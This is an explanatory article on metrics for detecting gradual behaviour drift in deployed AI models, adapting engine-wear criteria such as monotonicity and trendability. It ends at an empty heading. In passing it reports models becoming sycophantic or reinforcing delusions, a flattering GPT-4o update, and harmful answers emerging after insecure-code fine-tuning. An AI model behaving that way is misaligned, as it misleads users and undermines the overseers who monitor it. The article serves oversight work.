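# Choosing monitoring metrics that detect gradual behaviour drift in deployed AI models

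## What is gradual behaviour drift, and what would a metric need to show?

A deployed AI model is one that people are using, such as a chatbot, a program that reads X-rays, or a language model that other software calls over the internet. Developers test a model before release, but the results hold only for the model as it was when tested. Its behaviour can change afterwards. It may get worse at arithmetic, start refusing requests it used to answer, or start answering requests it used to refuse. Behaviour drift means any such change in what the model can do or how safely it behaves.

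Drift is gradual when it builds up over many measurements in steps that are small compared with the measurement noise, which is how much repeated measurements of an unchanged model differ. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) contrasts a sudden drop in performance, which stands out as an anomaly, with a slow decline, which can go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. Monitoring requires a metric, a quantity measured repeatedly on the deployed model to see whether its behaviour has changed. Possible metrics do not all respond to the same changes. Engineers who monitor machine wear face a similar choice of metrics, and they score the candidates by criteria such as whether the quantity keeps moving in one direction. Whether those criteria pick good metrics for AI models depends on what drift in an AI model consists of and how closely it resembles wear.

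### What can change

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the weights, the software that runs them and the input text all stay the same, the model will answer next year as it does today, apart from some random variation. Its behaviour therefore drifts only when someone changes the weights or the system around the model, or when users ask for different things.

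Weights change more often than customers may realise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, lists three routes: providers update models under unchanged names, businesses fine-tune them (train them further on specialised material), and training pipelines feed a model's own filtered outputs back into it. A change made for one task can also affect behaviour on others. Kaplan cites Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that developers adopt new versions of ordinary software components knowingly, whereas model providers replace weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind the same API endpoint, the address a customer's program uses to reach the model.

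The surrounding system includes the system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before every conversation), the tools and documents available to the model, and the software and hardware that run it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that some providers might quietly serve compressed copies of a model to save money, or switch to lighter models at busy hours. They also cite three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the platform X. A single ChatGPT conversation may involve more than one model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the service had begun testing a router that can send individual messages on sensitive topics to a different model. Logs from such a service mix the output of two models, and the proportion from each can change even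 if neither model does.

Changes in what users ask have been studied for longer, because they affect every predictive model. Guan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. The inputs may change, as when a hospital applies a model trained on elderly patients to younger ones. The outcomes may become more or less common, as in an epidemic. Or the right answer for the same input may change, as when a new clinical guideline reclassifies a patient. In one of their examples, models that predicted acute kidney injury still ranked patients by risk about as well after nine years, but the probabilities they assigned had drifted away from the true rates. A hospital that tracked only the ranking would have missed this drift. With chatbots, longer prompts can also degrade a model's output, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) counts them among the sources of drift.

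People can easily mistake random variation for drift. Most services pick each token partly by chance, and the underlying probabilities also vary because a request is processed alongside other users' requests and may run on different hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the returned values fluctuated around a steady average. Such variation makes some reported drift hard to interpret. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology examination when researchers repeated the questions several months later, but that figure alone can't show how much of the difference came from a change in the model. Kaplan reports that in another study, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, the same model version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Those rates come from other tasks, so they can't simply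 be subtracted from the 25.5%. Interpreting the radiology figure requires a null test, in which researchers measure an unchanged model twice on the same questions and use the difference to estimate how much apparent drift is noise.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest documented cases of a model changing while its name stayed the same. The study examined whether chatbots encourage delusional and conspiratorial thinking. It built on SpiralBench, a benchmark that stages long conversations between two language models. Kimi K2 plays a trusting user who is open to strange ideas, and the other model is the chatbot under test. Each conversation starts from a fixed opening message and runs for 20 turns.

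A grader then checks every reply for eight behaviours. Four are negative (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions, harmful advice) and four are positive (pushing back, de-escalating, redirecting the conversation, referring the user to outside help). The grader gives each flag a strength from 1 to 3 and can flag the same behaviour several times in one reply. The "mean behaviour intensity" for each behaviour is the sum of its strengths in each turn, averaged over turns and conversations.

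SpiralBench tested ChatGPT-5 in mid-August 2025, shortly after its launch, through the API name gpt-5-chat-latest. Kirgis and colleagues used the same name in early October and compared the two runs on the 14 opening messages they shared, with GPT-5 as the grader. The model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but by October positive behaviour outweighed negative by a factor of the same order. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months, whereas a fault in the simulated user or the grading should have changed both models' scores.

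The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Research assistants also graded the October conversations and gave average scores of 5.05 for positive behaviour (standard error 0.80) and 1.95 for negative (0.65), a ratio of about two and a half rather than ten. The August comparison relies on the AI grader alone.

A model update may explain the change in behaviour. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias for whichever version ChatGPT is currently using. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records an update to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, meant to improve its handling of users in distress. Only the dates link this update to the reversal, and a test in "early October" could have taken place before or after the 3rd. If the update did cause the reversal, the change was a single deliberate step and an improvement. Whatever the cause,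 two measurements could not have distinguished a sudden change from a gradual one.

OpenAI's figures for the August and October versions show that detecting a change can depend on which behaviour is measured. On a test of responses to users with signs of psychosis or mania, the share of answers that avoided disallowed content rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI had built that test around cases its models handled badly, so the low starting value does not describe ordinary traffic. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, went from 0.46 to 0.44, so a customer who tracked only factual accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a change.

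### Candidate metrics

The plainest candidate is a score on a probe set, a fixed collection of questions put to the model at each measurement. Because the questions stay the same, a change in users' requests cannot move the score. Kaplan's probe set for self-interest, for instance, has 30 questions in six paraphrases each, and the score is the share of answers in which the model declines resources or powers that its task does not require. *RADE* (2026) proposes a variant that needs no correct answers. It sorts each response by outcome (answer, abstain, escalate to a human, authorise an action) and computes

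$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ of the system gives for request $x$. The result is the share of requests that versions $t$ and $t+1$ treat differently. It flags improvements and regressions alike, and it misses any change in content that leaves the outcome the same.

Some indicators are measured in live traffic instead of a test, such as the share of requests refused, the length of answers and users' satisfaction. *Evaluation Blindness* recommends them because ordinary error monitoring does not react when a provider silently replaces a model. Its example is GPT-4 in March 2023, when developers noticed changes in coding style and instruction-following but no alert had fired. The drawback is that these indicators can shift because of a change in either the model or its use. If the refusal rate climbs, the model may have become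 stricter, or more people may be asking for things it always refused.

Many behaviours have no answer key, so a person or another language model has to judge them. These judges can grade probe answers or live conversations, and their quality varies greatly with the behaviour. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two human graders agreed fairly well on the strength of referrals to outside help (a correlation of 0.68 across turns), but much less on sycophancy (0.21). They agreed least on harmful advice (0.09), the behaviour a safety team would most like to track. With all behaviours pooled, GPT-5 agreed with each human somewhat better than the humans agreed with each other.

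A distance between output distributions leaves the meaning of the answers aside and asks only whether the model's probabilities have moved. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the API returns for the likeliest tokens. They repeat this, average the values for each token, and compare two dates by

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

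where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ on the two dates and $n$ is the number of tokens. In laboratory trials the method could pick up a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, against $332 for a test built on 100 algebra questions. The team watched 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months and found likely changes at several of them, including nine among the 14 endpoints of one provider, Fireworks. Not every service allows this: of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% return the necessary values. And $S$ has no good or bad direction. New server software and a damaged safety policy can both raise it.

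Researchers can also measure a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. They look for a direction among these numbers that separates responses showing a trait from those that do not, then track how far the model has moved along it. Kaplan did this with code published by Nghiem and colleagues and found that in one model the measurements changed while the answers stayed the same. The method requires access to the weights or at least to the running computation, which customers of a closed model do not have.

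### Choosing among them

There is no agreed procedure for choosing from this list. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with, by its own count, more than 250 participants. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) published the results as NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They conclude that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring are still "nascent". They sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Under functionality, they list detecting performance degradation and drift as a barrier, along with the lack of established baselines and thresholds, good reference data to check answers against, and cheap ways to track a system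 over long periods.

One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others worried about the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. A team that tracks answer length because the logs already contain it is arguably doing this. Rao and colleagues set out to document problems and opinions, so their report is evidence of what practitioners lack but provides little evidence about which methods work. It leaves open whether existing metrics suffice.

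Engineers who maintain machines do have a procedure. In prognostics, the branch of engineering that predicts when equipment will fail, Coble and Hines (2009), in *Identifying Optimal Prognostic Parameters from Data*, describe a method that begins with a model of how damage accumulates:

$$y_{ij} = \eta(t_j, \phi, \theta_i) + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the measured damage of unit $i$ at time $t_j$. The function $\eta$ gives the shape of the damage path, $\phi$ contains the parameters shared by all units, $\theta_i$ contains those specific to unit $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is measurement noise. The engineer fits the curve to a machine in service and extends it to a critical level $D$, at which the machine counts as failed. The time left until the curve reaches $D$ estimates the machine's remaining life.

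That only works if the measured quantity changes consistently, and Coble and Hines give three criteria for this. It should keep moving in one direction (monotonicity), follow the same course in different machines (trendability), and reach similar values in all machines at failure (prognosability). Coble applied these criteria to simulated turbofan engines and to wear in milling equipment in her dissertation, *Merging Data Sources to Predict Remaining Useful Life*.

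The method assumes records from a population of identical units working under similar conditions, which an AI deployment rarely has. A provider may run thousands of copies of a model, but they share the same weights, and an update to all of them changes them all alike. For this method, they count as one unit observed many times. Separately fine-tuned copies or different models are closer to a population of units, but they may not change in the same way.

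A language model also has no obvious failure point. Engineers run some machines until they break, which fixes $D$, although Coble and Hines allow engineering judgement as a substitute when the meaning of the measurement is clear. For an AI model, judgement is usually the only option. Guan and colleagues define degradation as a fall in performance by more than a preset margin, but somebody has to choose that margin. For example, they would have to decide how many more sycophantic replies per conversation count as failure before they could calculate prognosability.

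The requirement that a metric move steadily in one direction assumes that machines do not recover. Coble and Hines name batteries as an exception, since a battery may recover a little during short periods of rest. An AI model is more like a battery in this respect, because its provider can undo a change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, users complained that it flattered them excessively, and after a week the company rolled the update back. A metric that tracked the flattery accurately would have risen and then fallen, so it would have scored worse on a criterion that favours steady movement.

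## What do monotonicity, trendability and prognosability measure?

Coble and Hines intended each of their three criteria to range from zero, for an unsuitable metric, to one, for an ideal one. The calculations use only counts, averages and standard deviations. In an invented example that can illustrate all three, a developer fine-tunes three copies of a language model on the same mildly harmful data. At six points during fine-tuning, the developer puts 100 probe questions to each copy and counts the harmful answers.

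| Copy | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 13 |

Each copy is a unit, and the count of harmful answers is the candidate metric. For now, let the sixth reading stand for failure.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity compares the number of upward steps with the number of downward steps:

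$$\text{Monotonicity}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{n_i^{+}}{n_i-1}-\frac{n_i^{-}}{n_i-1}\right|.$$

Here $M$ is the number of units and $n_i$ is the number of readings from unit $i$, so there are $n_i-1$ steps between readings. The values rose at $n_i^{+}$ of those steps and fell at $n_i^{-}$. Coble and Hines define these counts using derivatives, which is equivalent because the derivative between two readings has the same sign as the step.

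Copy A's steps are +1, +2, −1, +3 and +4. Four of the five go up and one goes down, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Copy B also scores 0.6, copy C never falls and scores 1, and the average is 0.73. Step size makes no difference, so copy A's fall of one answer counts as much as its rise of four.

Even an accurate metric scores lower on monotonicity when the system it tracks recovers, as with GPT-4o's flattery. *Health Index Estimation Through Integration of General Knowledge with Unsupervised Learning* (Bajarunas, Baptista and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated aircraft engines whose true health is known. Their true health index scored only 0.50 on monotonicity, probably because the simulation includes maintenance between flights, which lets an engine recover a little. For laboratory batteries, the true index scored 0.97.

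### Prognosability

Prognosability describes how closely the units agree at the moment of failure:

$$\text{Prognosability}=\exp\left(-\frac{\operatorname{std}_i\,(p_i^{\text{fail}})}{\operatorname{mean}_i\,|p_i^{\text{start}}-p_i^{\text{fail}}|}\right),$$

where $p_i^{\text{start}}$ and $p_i^{\text{fail}}$ are the metric's values for unit $i$ at the start and at failure. The numerator is the spread of the failure values, and the denominator is the average distance the metric travelled. The exponential turns a ratio of zero into a score of one and a very large ratio into a score near zero.

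In the example, the three copies end at 11, 9 and 13 harmful answers, with a sample standard deviation of 2. Their counts changed by 9, 6 and 12, or 9 on average, so the prognosability score is exp(−2/9), or 0.80. Dividing by the average change matters because a spread of two harmful answers is tolerable when the metric has moved by nine but not when it has moved by one.

### Trendability

Trendability is meant to show whether all units trace a curve of the same shape. Coble and Hines summarise each unit's shape in one number, $t_i$, and then look at how much that number varies:

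$$t_i=\frac{n_i^{+}}{n_i-1}+\frac{c_i^{+}}{n_i-2},\qquad \text{Trendability}=1-\operatorname{std}_i(t_i).$$

The first term is again the share of rising steps. In the second term, $c_i^{+}$ counts the places where the second derivative is positive, that is, where a step rises by more, or falls by less, than the step before it.

For copy A, the step-to-step changes are +1, −3, +4 and +1. Three of the four are positive, so $t_A$ = 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.55. Copy B gives 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 and copy C gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The standard deviation of the three is 0.28, so trendability is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

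Adding the two shares can hide opposite trends. If a copy's harmful answers climb quickly and then level off, all its steps rise and each is smaller than the last, so $t = 1 + 0$. If they drop quickly and then level off, $t = 0 + 1$. A population split evenly between the two would therefore get a perfect trendability score, and a perfect monotonicity score too, because that formula takes absolute values before averaging. Prognosability would usually reveal the split, since the end values would lie far apart. The problem may be rare in machines that only wear out, but one round of fine-tuning can make a model refuse more and another can make it refuse less. When these formulas are used on AI models, it helps to report the direction of each unit's trend next to the score.

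### The three illustrative populations

Coble and Hines show the scores for three groups of curves. The "good" curves rise steadily, share a shape and end close together. The "noisy" curves are the good curves with artificial measurement noise added. The "poor" curves differ in both shape and final value.

| Population | Monotonicity | Prognosability | Trendability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.00 | 0.976 | 1.00 |
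| Noisy | 1.00 | 0.789 | 0.935 |
| Poor | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.026 |

By the formula, a prognosability of 0.976 means that the spread at failure was about 2% of the distance the curves had moved. At 0.789 it was 24%, and at 0.264 it was 133%, so the poor curves' failure levels were spread over more than the distance they had moved. Since $t_i$ can only lie between 0 and 2, a trendability of 0.026 means that the curves were close to opposite in shape. A monotonicity of 0.5 means three steps in one direction for every step in the other.

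Monotonicity stayed at 1.00 in this illustration despite the noise, probably because the data had been smoothed, since raw noisy readings would sometimes have fallen. Coble and Hines advise smoothing real data before taking derivatives. They also warn that trendability is especially sensitive to noise, and they call its formula a working version.

### One name, several formulas

Later authors kept the names and changed the calculations. The help page MathWorks' *monotonicity*, part of the documentation for the engineering software MATLAB, offers two methods under one name. The "sign" method works from the direction of the steps. The "rank" method uses Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each reading by its place in order of size and asks how well that order agrees with the order in time. For $n$ readings without ties it is

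$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between a reading's rank by size and its rank by time. In copy A only the third and fourth readings are out of order, each by one place, so $\rho$ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Counting steps gave 0.6 for the same six numbers.

The gap between the two methods can be much wider, and in either direction. A metric that reads 10, 14, 12, 17, 15, 20 rises three times and falls twice, so step counting gives 0.2, but the rank correlation is 0.89 because the later readings are nearly all higher than the earlier ones. A second metric that reads 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 1 climbs slowly and then collapses. Step counting gives it 0.6, and the rank correlation is 0.14. A team that screened metrics by step counting would prefer the second metric, even though it ended lower than it started.

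Trendability has changed meaning more thoroughly. MathWorks' *trendability* cites the 2009 paper but gives a different formula:

$$\text{Trendability}=\min_{j,k}\,|\operatorname{corr}(x_j,x_k)|,$$

where $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the series of readings from units $j$ and $k$. The function compares every pair of units and reports the weakest correlation it finds. Before doing so it converts each unit's time to a percentage of its lifetime, so that a machine lasting 180 days and one lasting 230 can be laid over each other.

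For the three copies in the example, the MathWorks formula gives 0.88 without smoothing, and the 2009 formula gives 0.72. The difference grows when the curves bend differently. If one unit's metric rises with the square of time and another's with the square root, the correlation between them is still about 0.90, since both rise throughout. Their shape numbers are 2 and 1, which gives a 2009 score of 0.29. Unlike the 2009 formula, the MathWorks formula lets a single odd unit determine the score for the whole population, and adding units can lower that score but never raise it.

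Trendability can also mean correlation with time, which needs only one unit. *An Unsupervised Framework for Dynamic Health Indicator Construction* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines trendability as the absolute linear correlation between the smoothed metric and time, and measures monotonicity by counting steps on the smoothed curve. It compares eight indicators of wear in rolling bearings. On one bearing, an indicator built by kernel principal component analysis, a method for compressing many measurements into one, had the highest trendability of the eight, at 0.886, but a monotonicity of 0.026. No indicator exceeded 0.105 on monotonicity in any of the three tasks. A reader used to the rank version of monotonicity would take such low scores to mean no trend at all.

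Bajarunas and colleagues use "trendability" in both senses in a single paper. When they train their model, the term refers to a constraint that ties estimated damage to time. They describe this constraint as a Spearman correlation, but the formula they print is for ordinary linear correlation. When they evaluate the result, they use "trendability" to mean similarity of shape across a fleet.

### What the scores leave out

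MathWorks runs its three functions on the same example data, which contains six candidate signals from ten identical machines. Each signal is named for the shape of its curve. The third set of scores comes from the *prognosability* function.

| Signal | Monotonicity (rank) | Trendability (weakest correlation) | Prognosability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
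| Quadratic | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Cubic | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Logarithmic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Periodic | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The constant signal has no trend but scores 0.57 for prognosability, twice as much as the quadratic one. Noise determines both the spread of its final values and its apparent change from start to finish, so the size of the noise cancels out of the ratio. With independent, normally distributed noise and many units, the score settles near 0.41. A prognosability of 0.4 or 0.5 is therefore not evidence that a metric responds to anything.

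A metric can also change in the same way in every unit without tracking the damage. MathWorks' *Perform Prognostic Feature Ranking for a Degrading System Using Diagnostic Feature Designer* simulates ten gearboxes, each with a shaft fault that worsens every day for 15 days. One candidate metric, the frequency at which the vibration spectrum peaks, did not follow the fault and had the second-lowest monotonicity. It still scored high on trendability and prognosability because its curves were similar in all ten machines and ended at similar values. An AI metric such as average answer length might likewise follow the same course in every fine-tuned copy of a model merely because all the copies were trained on the same texts.

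Some authors add a fourth criterion, robustness, for how closely the readings keep to a smooth curve. Sun and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Robustness}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(-\left|\frac{y_k-y_k^{\text{tr}}}{y_k}\right|\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of readings, $y_k$ is a reading and $y_k^{\text{tr}}$ is the smoothed value at the same time. A reading of 10 against a smoothed value of 9 contributes exp(−0.1), or 0.90. Robustness says nothing about drift, since a perfectly flat metric would score one. In the same bearing test, the plain strength of the vibration scored 0.963 on robustness and 0.006 on monotonicity.

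Dividing by $y_k$ causes problems when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of probes in a week when the smoothed curve stands at 2%. That reading contributes exp(−1), or 0.37. If the developer had recorded the share of safe answers instead, the same data would give a reading of 99% against a smoothed 98%, which contributes 0.99. If no answer is harmful that week, the formula divides by zero when applied to the harmful share. Developers who want to compare the robustness of safety metrics would do better to divide by a fixed quantity, such as the range the metric can cover.

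The following table sorts the definitions by what they compute and lists the data each one needs.

| Calculation | Name, and who uses it | Several units? | Failure point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rising minus share of falling steps | Monotonicity: Coble and Hines, Sun and colleagues, MathWorks ("sign") | No | No |
| Rank correlation with time | Monotonicity: MathWorks ("rank") | No | No |
| Linear correlation with time | Trendability: Sun and colleagues | No | No |
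| Spread of the shape number $t_i$ | Trendability: Coble and Hines | Yes | No |
| Weakest correlation between two units | Trendability: MathWorks | Yes | Yes, to rescale time |
| Spread at failure over distance travelled | Prognosability: Coble and Hines, MathWorks | Yes | Yes |
| Closeness to the smoothed curve | Robustness: Sun and colleagues | No | No |

### What could count as a unit

Repeated fine-tunes are the closest equivalent to a batch of identical machines. A developer starts several copies from the same weights and trains them on the same kind of data, varying only the random order of the examples or the particular examples drawn. The number of training steps or the share of harmful data then replaces hours in service on the horizontal axis. High trendability across these copies means that the metric responds repeatably to this one kind of change, but it does not show how the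 metric would respond to a new system prompt or a compressed model.

Each kind of change needs its own score because pooling them can hide a metric's consistent response to each one. Engineers separate kinds of fault for the same reason, and MathWorks' functions can group machines by fault type and score each group separately. In the engine data that Coble and Hines studied, some candidate signals split into several groups of similar curves, which they thought might reflect different ways of failing. Similarly, if harmful fine-tuning lowered a model's refusal rate and a stricter system prompt raised it, refusal rate could look untrendable in the pooled data even if it responded consistently to each cause.

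A harder test is whether a metric follows the same course in models from several developers. If it does, a monitoring team has some reason to trust it on the next model. But the models start from different levels, which can lower prognosability without lowering trendability. If the refusal rate climbs from 2% to 10% in one model and from 30% to 60% in another, the correlation between the two curves may be near one, but the failure values are 50 percentage points apart, which lowers prognosability.

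Results from machines suggest that agreement within one group carries over poorly to others. Bajarunas and colleagues built one version of their engine health index from a mixture of short, medium and long flights, and it had a trendability of 0.98 on other engines from the same mixture. When they built it from short flights alone and applied it to medium and long ones, trendability fell to 0.75. The engines' true health scored 0.99 in both tests, so the engines were still wearing in much the same way and the drop came from the estimate. A grading model tuned on one model family's style of answer might fail in a similar way on another's.

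Customer groups are the easiest units to obtain, because a provider can split its logs by hospital, school or software firm without training anything. They are also the weakest substitute, because they all use the same model weights, so their curves will agree after an update whether or not the metric is good. Comparing groups is more useful for finding the source of a change. If a metric moves in one group and stays level in the rest, that group has probably begun to use the model differently.

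### What could count as failure

Bajarunas and colleagues count a battery as failed once it holds less than 60% of its nominal capacity, though it still works at 59%. Similarly, a model might count as failed once its score on a reference test has dropped by five percentage points.

The tolerance has to apply to something other than the metric being evaluated, or prognosability becomes circular. In the example of the three copies, suppose the developer declares failure at the first reading above eight harmful answers. Copy C then fails at its fifth reading, the failure values become 11, 9 and 11, and prognosability rises from 0.80 to 0.87. With more frequent readings, each copy would fail at a value just above eight, and the score would approach one for any metric that reached the threshold. The simulation that produced the aircraft engine data shows the same effect. It declares failure when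 the true health index reaches zero, so that index has a prognosability of 1.0.

Designers can also train an indicator so that its final values agree. *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models* (Tefera, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2025) trains a bearing indicator to stay at or above a level such as 0.9 in the first tenth of a bearing's life and to end at or below a level such as 0.05. These limits make the output easy to read but also push the final values together, so one could infer little about the underlying measurements from a high prognosability score. For an AI model, it is sounder to have human reviewers or a separate test decide when a copy has failed, and then to record each candidate metric at that moment.

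The developer should also choose the tolerance before looking at the curves. Sun and colleagues set their failure thresholds after seeing their indicators, at 0.75 for two bearings and 0.9 for a third. That suited their purpose of comparing forecasts, but a developer who sets the tolerance after seeing the curves can place it where they happen to meet.

Some copies may never cross the tolerance during the study, so they have no failure value. Leaving them out biases the score towards the copies that changed most. MathWorks' function does not detect missing failure values, because it treats the last reading of each series as the failure value. Its documentation specifies run-to-failure data, but the function still returns a score for other data. That score measures only how similar the copies' readings were when the study ended.

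Many monitoring teams have only one model, one history of readings and no failure. They can compute correlation with time, robustness, and monotonicity by either method. They cannot compute prognosability or either form of trendability that compares units. Software may still report a perfect score of one on both criteria, because a single value has no spread and some programs set its standard deviation to zero. To get real values, the team has to create more units by deliberately changing several copies of the model until some of them fail.

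## What does measurement noise do to these scores when drift is slow?

A team with one model and one history of readings can at least count steps, but the count may be of little use if the drift is slow. Suppose a model's refusal rate on a fixed probe set rises half a percentage point a week, while repeated measurements scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation of 3 points. Over 26 weekly readings the true rate rises by 12.5 points, enough for most customers to notice, yet the series gets about the same step-counting score as one with no drift.

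### Why step counting misses slow drift

Write the reading in week $t$ as $y_t = a + bt + \varepsilon_t$, where $b$ is the drift per reading and $\varepsilon_t$ is independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The step from one reading to the next is

$$y_{t+1}-y_t = b + \varepsilon_{t+1}-\varepsilon_t.$$

Each step contains two noise terms, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt2$. The chance that it goes up is $\Phi(b/(\sigma\sqrt2))$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Subtracting the chance of a fall gives the expected score:

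$$E[\text{share of rises}-\text{share of falls}] = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)-1.$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 3$, each step has a 54.7% chance of going up, so 25 steps include about 14 rises and 11 falls on average. The expected score is 0.09.

The Coble and Hines formula takes the absolute value of the difference between rises and falls. In a flat series, rises and falls are equally likely but seldom balance exactly, so a flat series of 26 readings scores about 0.10 on average. Taking the absolute value also raises the drifting series' average score, to about 0.12, so the criterion barely separates the two. A cutoff of 0.28 would wrongly flag only about 4% of flat series, but it would detect this drift only about one time in nine.

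Correlation with time does much better than step counting on the same readings. The 26 dates have a standard deviation of 7.5 weeks, so drift contributes a standard deviation of 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75 points and noise contributes 3. The correlation is then about 3.75/√(3.75² + 3²), or 0.78, while a flat series averages 0.16 in absolute value. Step counting compares only neighbouring readings, which differ by half a point of drift. Correlation also uses readings that are months apart, when the drift between them is larger than the noise.

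### The sampling interval

Averaging the weekly readings into six four-week months raises the drift per reading to 2 points and lowers the noise to 3/√4 = 1.5 points. The expected step-counting score rises from 0.09 to 0.65, although the model and the data are the same. The table also includes a team that measures daily, with 3 points of noise in each reading. The columns for the flat series give average absolute values.

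| Readings over six months | Step counting, drift | Step counting, flat | Correlation with time, drift | Correlation with time, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 daily | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 26 weekly | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 6 monthly averages | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

Step counting would rank a metric that never drifts but is read monthly (0.27) above one that drifts and is read weekly (0.09). Scores are therefore comparable only between metrics with the same sampling interval and the same number of readings. This matters because teams can often compute refusal rates from logs daily but can afford human grading only monthly.

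Monthly averaging leaves six readings with only five steps between them, so the score can only be 0.2, 0.6 or 1, and about 16% of series with no drift score 0.6 or more. The improvement from averaging also depends on the weekly errors being independent, because averaging does little to reduce errors that persist from week to week.

### How much unchanged models vary

Three points is towards the high end of the noise researchers have measured. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely token every time, did not remove the variation. One agent at that setting solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks,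 with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The runs usually diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and these small early differences led the agents to different solutions.

Measurement noise varies widely between benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports results from three runs of every benchmark. The standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less on several of the larger benchmarks but reached 4.2 on AA-LCR-Ar. A drift of half a point a week would soon show on the steadier benchmarks but could stay hidden for months on AA-LCR-Ar.

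An average score can also stay steady while many individual results change. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, repeated its tests five times on each of ten locally run models. The average score had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, but in 49 of the 280 pairings of model and task, the result switched between pass and fail at least once. These switches largely cancel in an average but add up in a metric that counts changed outcomes, such as the share $D$ proposed in *RADE*, so $D$ can be well above zero even when the model has not changed.

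Metrics based on exact wording have even less room to show drift. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts repeatedly to two small models and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the result was 0.24 for one model and 0.09 for the other. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both, so drift could hardly raise it further. Nicholson did not check whether the differently worded answers also differed in meaning.

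All these tests compare runs with one another and don't show how the noise behaves over months. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no significant drift over the three months, but about 20% of the variance in the averaged scores followed daily and weekly rhythms, which together moved the score by up to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They suggest that providers may save computation at busy hours, though they could not observe this. The result comes from one problem and one model.

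If such cycles are common, the timing of measurements can create a false drift. An evaluation that runs every eight days falls one weekday later each time, so its scores could rise smoothly for about four weeks and fall smoothly for the next four while the weekly average stayed level. Averaging over whole weeks avoids this, and in the GPT-4o data the weekly averages stayed close to the overall mean.

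Daily measurements of commercial models can't show how large this kind of variation is unless the version is known to be fixed, because the models themselves may be changing. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks on current models once a day in the second half of August 2026. The scores fluctuated enough to reorder the rankings, and the top three models often swapped places. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and OpenAI then announced that it had changed the model.

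### High scores without drift

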